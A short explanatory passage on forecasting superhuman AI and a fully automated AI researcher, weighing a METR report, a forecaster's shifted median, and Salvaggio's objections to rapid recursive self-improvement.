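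Uncertainty about when superhuman AI might arrive doesn't rule it out, even in the near term. If it were certain to arrive within the next 50 years, with every year equally likely, it would have a 10% chance of arriving in the next five. Lifland's median forecast for a fully automated AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 after METR's report. A forecast that can move three years because of one report is a reason to distrust precise dates, but the actual date could be earlier or later than predicted.

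Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, makes both kinds of objection. He mentions the share sale and the redactions in METR's report, which are reasons for caution about its estimate. His technical objection is stronger. Models have improved most at tasks whose answers a computer can check, and he argues that this doesn't show progress in the other abilities they would need to improve themselves. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, for example, agents failed to abandon approaches that weren't working. That is a good reason to doubt that the loop will soon run without people, regardless of Anthropic's share sale. But it concerns what agents could do in 2026, and better training or a different design might remove the weakness.
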